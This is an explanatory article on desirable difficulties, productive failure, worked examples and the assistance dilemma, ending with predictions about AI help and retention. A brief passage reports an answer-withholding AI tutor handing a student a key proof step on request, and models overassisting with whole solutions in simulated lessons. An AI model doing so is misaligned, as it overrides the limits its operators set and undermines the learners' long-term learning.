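# Do desirable difficulties and productive failure predict when AI help harms retention?

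## What are desirable difficulties and productive failure?

A desirable difficulty is a practice condition that lowers a learner's results at the time but improves what they later remember or can apply. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term in 1994 and developed the idea with Elizabeth Bjork. Productive failure is a teaching design in which learners attempt a problem they cannot yet solve and then receive instruction on the solution. The learning scientist Manu Kapur has worked on it since 2008. Both ideas are relevant to any kind of help, whether from a teacher, an answer key or an AI model, because help usually improves results during practice, and those results are a poor measure of how much someone has learned.

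### Performance and retention

Performance is how well a learner does during practice, with whatever help is available. Retention is what the learner can still recall or do after a delay, without help. Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Mental Model of Human Learning*, add transfer, the ability to apply knowledge in situations unlike those of the training. Teachers can see performance as it happens but have to wait to see retention and transfer, and the three do not always rise and fall together.

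Psychologists first noticed in rats that learning can occur without showing in performance. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days without reward, and these rats made as many errors as others that never got food there. On the eleventh day Tolman and Honzik put food at the end of the maze, and the rats' errors dropped at once to about the level of rats rewarded from the start.

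The opposite case, in which performance improves but little of the improvement lasts, matters more for teaching. Nicholas Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review decades of such results in *Learning Versus Performance*. In one of the plainest, a 1968 experiment on help, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some of them with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided learners did better in training and on the first tests afterwards, but six weeks later they did worse than the unguided learners and retained no more than people who had only watched.

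Anyone who judged that experiment by the practice sessions would have chosen the guidance. Learners often make the same mistake about themselves. When the British postal service taught its workers to type postcodes, those who practised for several hours a day reached any given standard in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out kept the skill better. The second group liked their training less because they felt they were falling behind, as indeed they were during training. In another experiment, people studying word pairs predicted the same recall for an immediate test, a test the next day and a test a week later, though their actual recall fell with the delay. In one survey, 93 per cent of undergraduates rated massed study (everything in one go) as more effective than study spread over time. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*,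 therefore warn that improving how people learn can mean going against both common teaching practice and learners' intuitions.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, restate their 1992 theory of memory, which underlies desirable difficulties. Each item in memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well learned the item is, meaning how richly it connects with other things the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily the item comes to mind now, given the current cues. A hotel guest's room number has high retrieval strength but very low storage strength. A childhood telephone number may be the reverse, impossible to recall but quick to relearn.

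Performance at any moment depends on retrieval strength alone. Storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning, and the Bjorks assume that people never lose it. Studying or recalling an item raises both strengths. They assume that retrieval strength grows more when storage strength is already high, and that storage strength grows less when retrieval strength is already high. This last assumption implies that going over something still fresh in the mind adds almost nothing lasting, and that a little forgetting makes the next round of study more useful.

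Researchers can't measure storage strength directly, so they infer it from how slowly people forget or how fast they relearn. The theory would explain nothing if it only redescribed who did well on the later test. But experimenters can test the theory by lowering retrieval strength, for example by adding a delay or removing a cue, and then checking whether retention rises. Desirable difficulties are, more or less, the ways of lowering retrieval strength that have been found to improve retention.

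*Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes several desirable difficulties, of which spacing is the simplest. In one study, high school students learned French vocabulary either for thirty minutes on a single day or for ten minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost identically immediately after the last session, but the students who had spaced their study recalled more a week later. According to the theory, retrieval strength fell between sessions, so each return to the list added more storage strength.

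Interleaving means mixing problems of different kinds instead of finishing one kind before starting the next. Students learning to compute the volumes of four unusual solids solved more practice problems when the problems were grouped by kind. A week later, however, those students solved 20 per cent of new problems, while students who had practised in mixed order solved 63 per cent. Interleaving also spaces out problems of the same kind, and researchers have disputed whether it helps in any other way. It may also push learners to notice how the kinds differ, which they don't need to do when all the problems in a block are of the same kind.

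In a study of varied practice, eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target on the floor that they couldn't see as they threw. Half always threw from three feet, and the others threw from two and four feet but never from three. On a later test at three feet, the children who had never practised that distance threw more accurately. The two strengths seem to explain less here than usual, and the Bjorks suggest that varying the distance taught children something about how to adjust a throw.

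People also remember an answer better when they generate it than when they read it. Those who see "hot" and must supply its opposite remember "cold" better than those who read the finished pair. The Bjorks conclude that learners waste an opportunity to learn when they look up an answer, or let somebody else provide it, when they could have produced it themselves. Even a wrong guess can help. In a set of experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people saw a word such as "whale" and guessed the word paired with it. They almost always guessed wrong ("ocean", say, or "big") before seeing the correct word, "mammal", but they later remembered the pair better than pairs they had only studied.

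Retrieval practice, which is recalling material from memory instead of rereading it, is closely related to generation. All these difficulties are desirable only if the learner has the background knowledge to respond to them.

### Rereading against recall

The best-known demonstration of retrieval practice comes from two experiments in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006). In the first, 120 undergraduates studied two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, each divided into 30 ideas for scoring. Every student read one passage twice, for seven minutes each time. They read the other once for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember, without feedback. A third of the students took a final recall test after five minutes, a third after two days, and a third after a week.

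| Share of ideas recalled | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Difference | 0.52 SD for rereading | 0.95 SD for recall | 0.83 SD for recall |

Rereading gave better results after five minutes, but the other method was better for any exam more than a day or two away, so a student who compared them after five minutes would have chosen the wrong one for such an exam.

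The bottom row gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), the unit in which researchers compare effects on different tests. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and an effect size is the gap between two groups' averages divided by that spread:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ SD of the scores

A week later, the average score was 14 percentage points (0.83 SD) higher after recall than after rereading, which implies an SD of about 17 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score after recall was above roughly 80 per cent of the scores after rereading, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

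Between the five-minute and two-day tests, recall of the reread passage fell by 27 points and recall of the other passage fell by 7. Between two days and a week, both fell by 12. The protection appears to have come almost entirely in the first two days, although this is tentative because different students took each test.

A recall test gives students a less complete second look at the material than rereading does. The rereaders saw the whole passage again, while the students who wrote from memory revisited only the 70 per cent or so that they could recall.

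In the second experiment, 180 students spent four periods on one passage. Some read it in all four periods, some read it in three and took one recall test, and some read it in one and took three tests. After five minutes they recalled 83, 78 and 71 per cent respectively. After a week the order was reversed, at 40, 56 and 61 per cent, though the five-point difference between one test and three is too small to be sure of. The students who only read had gone through the passage about 14 times, compared with about 3.4 times for those who took three tests. Before leaving, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. The students who only read remembered the least after a week but had given the highest ratings, averaging 4.8 against 4.0 for those who took three tests.

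The two-strength theory fits this pattern well. Rereading a passage keeps it easy to recall, so retrieval strength is high five minutes later and little storage strength accumulates. The benefit of testing is also not limited to this pair of experiments. *Rethinking the Use of Tests* (Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan, 2017) pooled the research on practice tests, in which students who took the tests often outperformed students who restudied.

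### Productive failure

Kapur started with a different question, namely what a class should do first when it meets a new concept. In direct instruction, the usual approach, the teacher explains the concept and its procedure, often with worked examples (problems shown with their full solutions), and the pupils then solve problems. Kapur reversed this order, so that pupils try to solve problems before the teacher explains the concept. In *Productive Failure*, Kapur and Roll illustrate the design with a study of 133 ninth-grade pupils in Singapore who were learning about standard deviation.

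The lesson began with pupils attempting a problem without guidance. They received a table of the goals that three footballers had scored in each of twenty seasons, and had forty minutes to devise a formula showing which player was the most consistent. The numbers were chosen so that every player averaged 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19. A pupil who compared averages, or subtracted the worst season from the best, got the same figure for all three players and could see without being told that the measure didn't work. The standard deviation, which here is the square root of the average squared distance between each season's goals and 14, does separate the players, at about 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 goals. Groups of pupils produced six solutions on average, using methods such as averages, graphs and differences between seasons, but none arrived at the standard deviation.

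Then the teacher compared the pupils' solutions, looking at what each formula captured and what it missed. The teacher presented the accepted formula and worked through it only after this comparison. The pupils finished with three practice problems, which the class discussed.

Pupils in the comparison classes had the same teacher and the same four 50-minute periods. They started with the explanation and worked examples, then tackled the footballer problem using only the formula they had just learned, and finished with the same three practice problems. On a test the next day, the two groups did about equally well at calculating a standard deviation. The pupils who had struggled first did better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does, at correcting faulty alternatives, and at solving problems on normalisation, a related idea they hadn't been taught.

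Kapur and Roll propose four mechanisms. The attempt activates what pupils already know and shows them where it falls short. It draws their attention to the features that matter, such as the number of seasons or the distance from the average. Pupils explain and elaborate those features, and the instruction then assembles them into the concept. Other researchers add that failure makes learners aware of gaps in their knowledge and curious about how to fill them. In the Singapore classes, pupils who generated more solutions also scored higher on the test, which fits this account, although abler pupils might both generate more solutions and score higher anyway.

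In *Impact of Explicit Failure and Success-driven Preparatory Activities on Learning*, Sinha, Kapur and colleagues (2019) tested whether failing at a problem before instruction helps students learn, or whether attempting it is enough. Some of the 221 students, all on a university data science course, got hints that steered their first attempts towards the right approach. Others had to use unsuitable methods, such as a histogram where a scatterplot was needed. Everyone then received the same instruction. On three of four tests of understanding, students steered towards failure beat those given the most specific hints, but had no clear advantage over those given vaguer ones. The result is suggestive at best, because between 12 and 57 per cent of students dropped out at various stages and the researchers filled in the missing scores statistically.

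### How large is the effect?

The Singapore study has a weakness common in school research. Whole existing classes received one kind of lesson or the other, and classes differ in ways that nobody measures. A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance. With enough people, the initial differences between groups even out, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (Kapur, 2014) reports two randomised studies. Both orders of teaching led to high procedural knowledge, and the learners who tried the problem first again showed better understanding and transfer.

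Kapur and Roll cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur that pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before instruction scored 0.36 SD higher on conceptual understanding and transfer than students who were taught first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.20 to 0.51. That puts the average learner who tried first above about 64 per cent of those taught first. The difference on procedural knowledge was effectively zero (−0.03 SD). When lessons followed Kapur's design principles closely, the advantage on understanding and transfer rose to as much as 0.58 SD.

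The 0.36 is more trustworthy than the 0.58. About half of the comparisons did not assign learners at random, and these met 77 per cent of the design's criteria on average, compared with 32 per cent for the randomised ones. Following the design closely may well make lessons work better, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of not randomising. Sinha and Kapur also report a figure of 0.87 after correcting for unpublished results. This is hard to take at face value, because such a correction would normally lower an average and their method uses only statistically significant results.

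Kapur and Roll say that a lesson faithful to the productive failure design has about three times the effect of a year with a good teacher. This comparison is too generous because an experiment tests pupils on the one concept they have just studied, and pupils can improve a lot on one concept in a few lessons. Scores on exams that cover a year's work change far less because those exams test much more material.

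### Memory and understanding

Both ideas treat struggle as useful, but they focus on different kinds of learning. The Bjorks' theory is mainly about memory, and its typical learner has already met the material and needs to retain it. Roediger and Karpicke's students, for example, had read a passage before they were asked to recall it, and they benefited without feedback or further teaching. Productive failure is mainly about conceptual understanding and transfer, and it always ends in instruction. Without the lesson, the Singapore pupils would have had only half a dozen formulas that did not work. Kapur told Terada, in an interview for the education site Edutopia, that failure builds awareness and the desire to learn but cannot by itself put the knowledge together, so a teacher or expert has to step in at that point.

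The two ideas also differ on whether learners should succeed during practice. The Bjorks expect a difficulty to help when the learner can eventually overcome it, whereas Kapur picks problems that the class will almost certainly not solve. The positions still overlap, because Bjork and Bjork allow that an attempt may help even if it only calls up relevant knowledge before later study. The guess about the whale is a very small productive failure in this sense, with the right answer following a moment later. But that guess takes seconds and strengthens a single association, while forty minutes on the footballer problem gives a pupil some idea of what a measure of consistency has to do.

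The tests also differ in timing. Roediger and Karpicke's students were tested up to a week after studying, and some of the experiments on spacing and interleaving had delays of a week or more. The Singapore pupils took their test the day after the lessons ended, so their results don't show how much they would have understood a month later. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to save productive failure for three to five key concepts in a semester. For routine skills such as calculating a mean, they find it no more effective than direct instruction.

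## When does difficulty fail to help learners?

Many ways of making study harder don't improve learning. Noise from a building site makes a lesson harder to follow but doesn't help pupils remember it. Bjork and Bjork call a difficulty desirable only if it prompts useful mental activity, such as recalling an answer.

### Success, feedback and persistence

Difficulty helps only if learners can overcome it, so the right amount depends on what they already know. *Does difficulty moderate learning?* (Pyke, Lunau and Javadi, 2024) describes two experiments on learning easy and hard items. In the first, retrieval practice worked well overall, but people remembered more of the easy items than the hard ones. The experimenters suspected that people had recalled too few of the hard items correctly during practice. In the second, they gave the hard items six learning sessions and the easy ones four.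 Retrieval practice then seemed to help the hard items more, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Learners who get things wrong also need correction. Pyke and colleagues point out that without it, someone can practise a wrong answer and not find out until the final test. Roediger and Karpicke's students managed without feedback, but they could already recall most of the passage. The people who tried to guess the word paired with "whale" saw the right answer straight afterwards. Feedback presumably matters more when learners can get less right on their own.

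Difficulty can also fail to help because learners give up. De Bruin, Biwer and colleagues (2023), in *Worth the Effort*, describe learners who resist desirable difficulties because the work feels hard and they think they are learning little. Bjork and Bjork admit that they neglected motivation for years and once naively assumed that showing people the benefits would be enough. Experiments can hide this problem because participants who agree to an hour of recall tests usually finish them, while a student at home can stop.

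### Worked examples and cognitive load

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller has developed since the 1980s, poses a more serious challenge because it implies that extra difficulty can harm beginners even when they are willing to persist. According to the theory, people hold what they are currently thinking about in working memory, which can handle only a few new pieces of information at once. This limit doesn't apply to knowledge already stored in long-term memory. Beginners who have to work out a solution themselves use most of their working memory searching for it and have little left for learning the method. A worked example frees that capacity by showing them the steps.

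This is the usual explanation for the worked-example effect, in which novices learn more from studying solved problems than from solving problems themselves. The effect seems to contradict the generation effect, the benefit of producing an answer oneself. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018) argue in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* that both effects are real but apply to different material.

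They distinguish tasks by element interactivity, which is the number of parts a learner must hold in mind together to understand the task. Someone learning the foreign word for "cat" has one element to hold in mind, because they can learn it without the other words on the list. Solving 2*x* + 5 = 3 may involve a dozen or more for a beginner, counting the symbols and the relations between them. Someone fluent in algebra recognises the equation and its solution as a single element. Element interactivity therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. It also differs from difficulty in the ordinary sense, since a long vocabulary list may take far more effort to learn than one equation but puts less strain on working memory at any moment.

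A 2015 study that Chen and colleagues describe tested this with geometry. Novices learned the formulae better by generating them, but they learned more from worked examples when they had to use the formulae to solve problems. Both tasks were simple for more advanced students, who learned more by generating. Further experiments found that generation helped with simple material and worked examples helped with complex material, including on delayed tests.

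Guidance that helps a novice can hinder an expert, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The expert misses the chance to practise producing the answer and has to process an explanation that adds nothing.

Guidance can also help learners benefit from difficulty. In a 1994 geometry experiment, students received problems that varied either only in their numbers or in both numbers and format. The extra variety improved learning for students who studied worked examples, but not for those who had to solve the problems. The examples may have freed enough working memory for students to notice how the formats differed.

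### Does retrieval practice weaken with complex material?

In 2015 Tamara van Gog and Sweller argued that the advantage of retrieval practice over restudy shrinks as element interactivity rises, and may disappear. Chen and colleagues review the experiments behind this view. Primary school pupils learning to read a bus timetable did better on an immediate test after studying only worked examples than after studying an example and then solving a problem. When the test came a week later, problem-solving still gave no advantage. In another experiment, students learned to find faults in electrical circuits. Both methods worked equally well at first, but students who had only studied examples did better on a delayed test. Roediger and Karpicke found the opposite with prose passages.

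Several memory researchers rejected the claim. *Learning depends on knowledge* (Carvalho, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger, 2022) recounts the dispute and cites Karpicke and Aue's reply, which listed many experiments in which retrieval practice improved learning from complex texts. The critics also objected that nobody had measured element interactivity, so a reviewer could classify material as complex or simple to suit the argument. They further objected that students in the worked-example experiments solved each problem right after seeing a similar one solved. The Bjorks' theory also predicts little benefit in that case, because retrieval strength is still high.

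Some later experiments answered part of this criticism by comparing simple and complex material. Chen and colleagues report a 2017 series in which testing helped with simple material and either made no difference or did harm with complex material. But in the critics' own experiments, recall helped people remember both connected and scrambled texts, so complexity alone probably doesn't determine whether testing helps.

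Carvalho and colleagues propose that whether difficulty helps depends on if the learner is acquiring a fact or a skill. Learning a fact only requires remembering one correct response, while learning a skill requires working out which features of an example matter and applying them to new cases. The researchers taught people either the formulae for the areas of four shapes or how to calculate those areas. For each shape, some people studied one example and then practised three times, while others alternated two study trials with two practice trials. As the researchers had predicted, people did better on the formulae with more practice and better on the calculations with more study. However, the final test came only minutes later, so the experiment is weak evidence about retention.

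These results suggest that someone new to a procedure with several steps should study a few solved examples before trying to reproduce it. Retrieval practice becomes more useful once the steps are familiar. The results give much less reason to avoid retrieval practice with a difficult text that a student has read and largely understood.

### When productive failure fails

Kapur's design seems to ignore this advice, since pupils attempt a complex problem with no example to follow. In *When Productive Failure Fails*, Sinha and Kapur (2019) looked for cases where the design had not worked. They collected 95 comparisons from 57 studies and recorded whether productive failure led to significantly better or worse conceptual understanding or transfer than another way of teaching.

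| Alternative to productive failure | Productive failure better | No significant difference | Productive failure worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction first, then problems | 36 | 17 | 7 |
| Problems with guidance, then instruction | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Another preparatory activity, then instruction | 11 | 7 | 4 |

Productive failure usually did better than instruction first, and Sinha and Kapur attribute most of the exceptions to lessons that did not follow the design. The design requires teachers to build the explanation on the pupils' own attempts. Teachers did this in 23 of the 36 comparisons where productive failure did better, 6 of the 17 with no significant difference, and none of the 7 where it did worse.

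The pattern is striking, but the seven losses come from only four articles, and productive failure also won 13 times without this feature. Sinha and Kapur also classified the studies after their results had been published. Counting significant results can also put a small study in the middle column because it missed a real difference.

The second row of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that failure itself is useful. Trying the problem first may matter more than failing at it. Pupils who received guidance during their first attempt usually learned as much as those who struggled alone, and sometimes more. There are only 13 such comparisons, but they are consistent with the data science experiment by Sinha, Kapur and colleagues, which found no clear advantage for failure over vague hints.

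Sinha and Kapur also suggest why particular lessons failed. Children in the second to fifth grades may not know enough to produce any solutions worth discussing. In some tasks, learners can't tell that an attempt has gone wrong, so they reach the explanation without knowing what they need from it. Learners who mainly want to show their ability may stop trying when a problem could reveal what they can't do. Others become attached to their own methods and pay less attention to the accepted one. In one physics study, mistakes could set a whole electrical circuit on fire and force a restart, and this kind of failure was associated with poorer learning. Prompts to reflect on the failures didn't help, perhaps because the learners lacked a basic understanding of circuits.

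### A year of interleaving in Nigeria

Most of these studies cover a few lessons and test learners days or weeks later. *A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that ran for a full school year, from September 2018 to June 2019. It took place in 62 low-cost private schools in Nigeria, 59 of which were analysed, with 687 fifth-grade pupils. The company that runs the schools scripts almost every lesson on the teacher's tablet, so it could change the order of practice problems without changing much else.

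In every class the teacher solved some examples on the board, and pupils then solved problems themselves. In the comparison schools, all the problems were on the topic of the day. A set on percentages might ask pupils to convert eight fractions in a row. In the interleaving schools, pupils solved the same number of problems, but typically about half came from earlier lessons. They might convert a fraction, list the factors of 120, then convert another fraction. The trial can't separate the effect of mixing topics from that of spacing them out.

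Pupils took a test on each term's work and, five days after the programme ended, a test on the whole year. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour interleaving.

| Pupils | Term tests | End-of-year test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 1 SD below average at the start | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 1 SD above average at the start | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The term test results confirmed the earlier research. The questions covered topics taught about five weeks before, on average, so the benefit lasted well beyond a single lesson. But it had almost disappeared by the end of the year. Kremer and colleagues calculated that the early gains should have produced an advantage of 0.24 SD on the final test, based on how well term test scores normally predicted final scores. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the actual effect runs from −0.28 to 0.34, so the trial can't rule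 out a moderate long-term benefit or harm. However, the drop from the term tests to the final test is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02).

Lower achievers gained most on the term tests, which is unexpected under cognitive load theory because weaker pupils should have the least capacity to spare. They possibly gained more because they had already seen the teacher solve examples, and the mixed problems returned them to earlier lessons they hadn't mastered. It is less clear whether they kept their gains. The table shows almost no lasting benefit for pupils who started out behind. But in a second analysis, which compared the spread of final scores in the two sets of schools, scores near the bottom were about 0.49 SD higher with interleaving, and scores near the top were 0.33 SD lower. Those figures describe the same kinds of pupils only if interleaving didn't change how the pupils ranked, which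 is a strong assumption.

The advantage could have faded because the interleaving pupils forgot or because the others caught up. Kremer and colleagues think it's more likely that the others caught up. The schools held weekly revision lessons, and pupils sat up to eight tests before the final one, so everybody got spaced and mixed practice regardless of how their daily problems were arranged. Pupils in the comparison schools also did better on the final test than on the tests for the second and third terms. But the schools recorded only total marks, so nobody can check which topics pupils remembered.

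This result limits claims about how long the benefits last, but it doesn't refute the laboratory work. Memory experiments usually prevent further study during the delay, so they measure what people retain without revision. Their results are a good guide for someone who learns something once and doesn't return to it. School pupils return to the same mathematics repeatedly, and an early advantage may not survive that revision. Claims about effects over a year also need evidence covering that period. According to Kremer and colleagues, the longest interleaving programme tested in mathematics before this trial lasted four months, and its large effect of 0.83 SD was measured one month later.

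The subject matter may also limit how much interleaving helps. Chen and colleagues (2018) found little evidence that element interactivity affected this. But Hendrick (2026), in *The Monthly Dispatch*, summarises a newer study of 376 upper secondary students learning complex physics, in which interleaving alone brought no improvement.

### Is the idea circular?

If a difficulty counts as desirable only once it has improved a later test, then desirable difficulties improve retention by definition, and the theory predicts nothing about the next lesson. The conditions in this section can make this problem worse, because a defender of the theory can attribute any disappointing result to practice that was too hard, material that was too complex or a lesson that didn't follow the design. Any of these explanations may be true, but almost any theory can be defended with explanations chosen after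 the result is known.

The charge is fair against loose uses of the term, but less so against the Bjorks' theory of memory, which researchers can test by lowering retrieval strength. Pyke and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to recall "bread" from either a strong cue, "toast", or a weak one, "basket". People did worse with weak cues during practice but remembered the words practiced that way better on the final test. Experimenters can measure how closely two words are associated before anyone studies them, so they can identify the weak cues without knowing the test results.

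To settle how much difficulty is too much, researchers still have to fix the conditions in advance. Bjork and Bjork welcome a proposal from Hodges and Lohse, who study motor learning, to identify desirable difficulties before testing them. These should be relevant to the task, require something the learner isn't already doing, and be within the learner's power to solve. An earlier attempt by McDaniel and Butler (2011), *A contextual framework for understanding when difficulties are desirable*, considers the difficulty together with the material and the learner. *Cognition, memory, and education* sets out a similar framework and adds the final test, since practice should exercise the kind of thinking that the test will require. As for the material, the idea is that practice should add something the material doesn't already prompt. A well-told story leads readers to connect its events anyway,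 so an exercise that asks them to do so may add little.

Chen and colleagues object that the desirable difficulties framework doesn't measure how demanding the material is, and they propose element interactivity as a measure. This only helps if researchers count the elements before they see the scores, and the count depends on a judgement about what the learners know. A safer method is to test the learners first and record how often they succeed during practice. For example, a researcher could predict that pupils who solve at least half of their mixed problems and receive corrections will outscore pupils given grouped problems a month later. If the pupils met those conditions and scored no higher, the prediction would be wrong, and researchers could not explain the result afterwards by saying the difficulty was set at the wrong level.

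The Nigerian trial shows that such predictions can fail. The schools chose interleaving because earlier studies supported it, and the end-of-year test was a fair check for a lasting benefit. Catching up is a reasonable explanation for the missing benefit, but it came after the result and needs its own test, perhaps by varying how much revision pupils get. The same caution applies to the findings about high and low achievers. The trial's public registry entry, *A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (2025), first appeared in October 2025, seven years after the lessons began, so it can't show which of these comparisons the researchers had planned.

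## What do these theories predict about help from an AI model?

Anyone who helps a learner has to decide when to give help and when to withhold it. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who build and study tutoring software, called this the assistance dilemma. According to *Assistance dilemma*, from the Pittsburgh research centre LearnLab, learners who get too little help may flounder and waste time, while those who get too much may pay less attention and form no lasting memories. Supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning have argued for decades over how much help to give. LearnLab's view is that researchers should measure how much help works best for a given goal and level of knowledge, because picking a side won't settle the argument.

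### A formula for help

In 2008 Koedinger, Philip Pavlik and two colleagues proposed a formula for the dilemma, which Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, write as:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] ÷ [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the probability that the learner succeeds at a practice problem. Sb and Fb are the benefits of success and failure for later knowledge, and Sc and Fc are their costs, for example in minutes. The top of the fraction is the average benefit of attempting one problem and the bottom is its average cost, so L is the amount learned per minute. Help affects P first. LearnLab's *Assistance* equates assistance with the probability of good performance during training.

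The table applies the formula to a student practising algebra. All the numbers are invented. Benefits are in points on a later test taken without AI or other help, and time spent is in minutes.

| | No help | A hint | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success (P) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Benefit of success (Sb) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Benefit of failure (Fb) | 2 | 2 | – |
| Cost of success (Sc) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
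| Cost of failure (Fc) | 10 | 10 | – |
| Average benefit per problem | 3.6 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Average cost per problem | 9 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Learning per minute (L) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

With a hint, for example, the average benefit is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points and the average time is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 minutes, or 0.95 points a minute. Learning per minute rises with a little help and falls with a lot, which is the inverted U that Pavlik and Koedinger describe.

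The fall comes entirely from the row for the benefit of success, which assumes that learners gain less from a success when they had a lot of help. If the benefits and costs were the same at every level of help, L could only rise or only fall as P increased, so the best amount of help would always be either none or the maximum. The Bjorks' theory gives a reason for the assumption, which is that recalling something already easy to recall adds little storage strength.

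L can also mislead when applied to homework. If the student copied the answer in one minute instead of two, L would be 1.0 and copying would score higher than the hint, although the student would learn only about a sixth as much from each problem as with the hint. Copying might be worthwhile for someone who spent the saved time on more problems, but a student assigned ten problems usually stops after ten, so the average benefit per problem matters more.

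The formula also can't be used to predict anything until someone has estimated its values. Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model for the spacing of practice, but had only made progress towards one for the balance between examples and problems. For help from a chatbot, it is safer to predict which group will do better than by how much.

### What learners did with hints

Students could get answers from software long before chatbots. Many tutoring programs follow a student's work step by step and offer a sequence of hints, each more specific than the last. Sale and Muldner's *Learning with an algebra computer tutor* reproduces one such sequence from a geometry program. The student first sees an instruction to enter the radius of a circle, then a question about how to get it from the diameter, then the rule that a radius is half a diameter, and finally the answer, 46.5. Students often clicked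 straight through to the answer and copied it, which researchers call gaming the system.

Students can get answers from a chatbot by asking, even when it is an answer-withholding tutor, meaning a model instructed to give hints or questions instead of the solution. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a student responded to such a tutor's guiding questions with "Tell me the answer" and got a key step of the proof. Models may also offer too much without any pressure. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated lessons, models stepped in earlier and more often than people did, and tended to give whole solutions.

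Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, suggested that some students skip to the last hint because it is the quickest way to get a worked example, not because they are avoiding work. They used records from a geometry program to estimate how long each student typically spent thinking about a final hint, both before typing the answer and afterwards. Among 18 students who only solved problems, those who thought longer improved more between the first and last tests (a correlation of 0.48). Total time spent on the program correlated less strongly with improvement (0.23). Among another 19 students, who also had to name the theorem behind each answer, the correlation between thinking time and improvement was 0.41.

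Students who knew more at the start did not spend longer on the hints, so prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the pattern. Diligence might explain it, because a careful student would both read hints properly and learn more in other ways. The first group had only 18 students, so the true correlation there could be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.8.

Sale and Muldner compared the two kinds of hint by dividing 50 undergraduates between two versions of an algebra program. One version supplied the exact equation to type next, and the other gave only general hints, such as which variable to move. After up to 40 minutes of practice, the groups did about equally well on a test. Sale and Muldner conclude that asking for more hints went with more learning only when the hints were general. But in their regression, which adjusts for students' scores before practice, the number of general hints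 was almost unrelated to test scores, while each extra hint that gave the equation went with a score about 0.4 points lower out of 40.

This is weak evidence about chatbots because students were tested immediately after practice, when easy practice usually appears most effective. Each answer also covered only one of a problem's three or four steps, so even a student who copied every answer saw the whole solution step by step.

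Records of who asked for help are also hard to interpret because students tend to ask about what they don't know. Help can then look harmful simply because weaker students use more of it. In *Does help help*, Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008) used three methods to measure the effect of help. Two suggested that help hurt learning. The third, which assessed the students and the effect of help together, suggested that help improved long-term learning. Beck and colleagues consider the third method the strongest.

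*On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments* reduces this problem by comparing the same student across different skills. Overusing help was associated with poorer learning. On steps that students knew little about, repeated failed attempts were associated with better learning than asking for help. The proposed explanation, which is close to Kapur's, is that novices may need to attempt a solution before they can make sense of an explanation.

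Developers who judge help by its immediate results may choose the wrong kind. Schmucker (2025) compared types of help, such as hints and keyword definitions, and found that the type that helped students most when they retried a question was not always the best for later questions.

### Six predictions

All six predictions below rest on theories older than today's chatbots, so nobody could have adjusted the theories to fit chatbot results. The choice of predictions is less independent of those results, because anyone choosing in late 2026 already knows some of them. Stating in advance what would refute each prediction makes it harder to explain away a failed one. Only a trial large enough to detect the predicted difference can refute a prediction.

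1. Supplied answers raise scores during practice and lower scores on a later unaided test. This follows from research on generation and retrieval practice, because a learner who reads an answer loses the chance to produce it. The memory researcher Althea Need Kaminske, in *Unwanted Ease*, likewise compares AI help with cramming and rereading. The right comparison is with learners who practise the same problems without AI, can solve a fair share of them and receive corrections. Higher practice scores would confirm little, since help raises them almost by definition. The prediction fails if learners who were given answers do as well as the others on the unaided test.

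2. The loss falls on learners who take answers, not on those who ask for explanations. The main source is research on worked examples, since a bare answer contains no steps to study. The prediction fails if learners assigned to explanations lose as much as learners assigned to answers. Researchers have to assign them at random, because careful students may prefer explanations anyway. The Bjorks' theory is less lenient here than cognitive load theory, since a student who could have worked out the solution misses some practice by reading even an excellent explanation. The prediction is therefore safest for learners who can't yet solve the problem.

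3. Trying before getting help beats getting help first, mainly on understanding and transfer. This comes from research on productive failure, which found no advantage on procedures. Both groups should get the same explanation and spend the same total time, so that only the order differs. The prediction fails if trying first brings no advantage on understanding or transfer. It also fails if the advantage is just as large on routine procedures. That result would fit better with the finding from memory research that even a wrong guess makes the right answer easier to remember.

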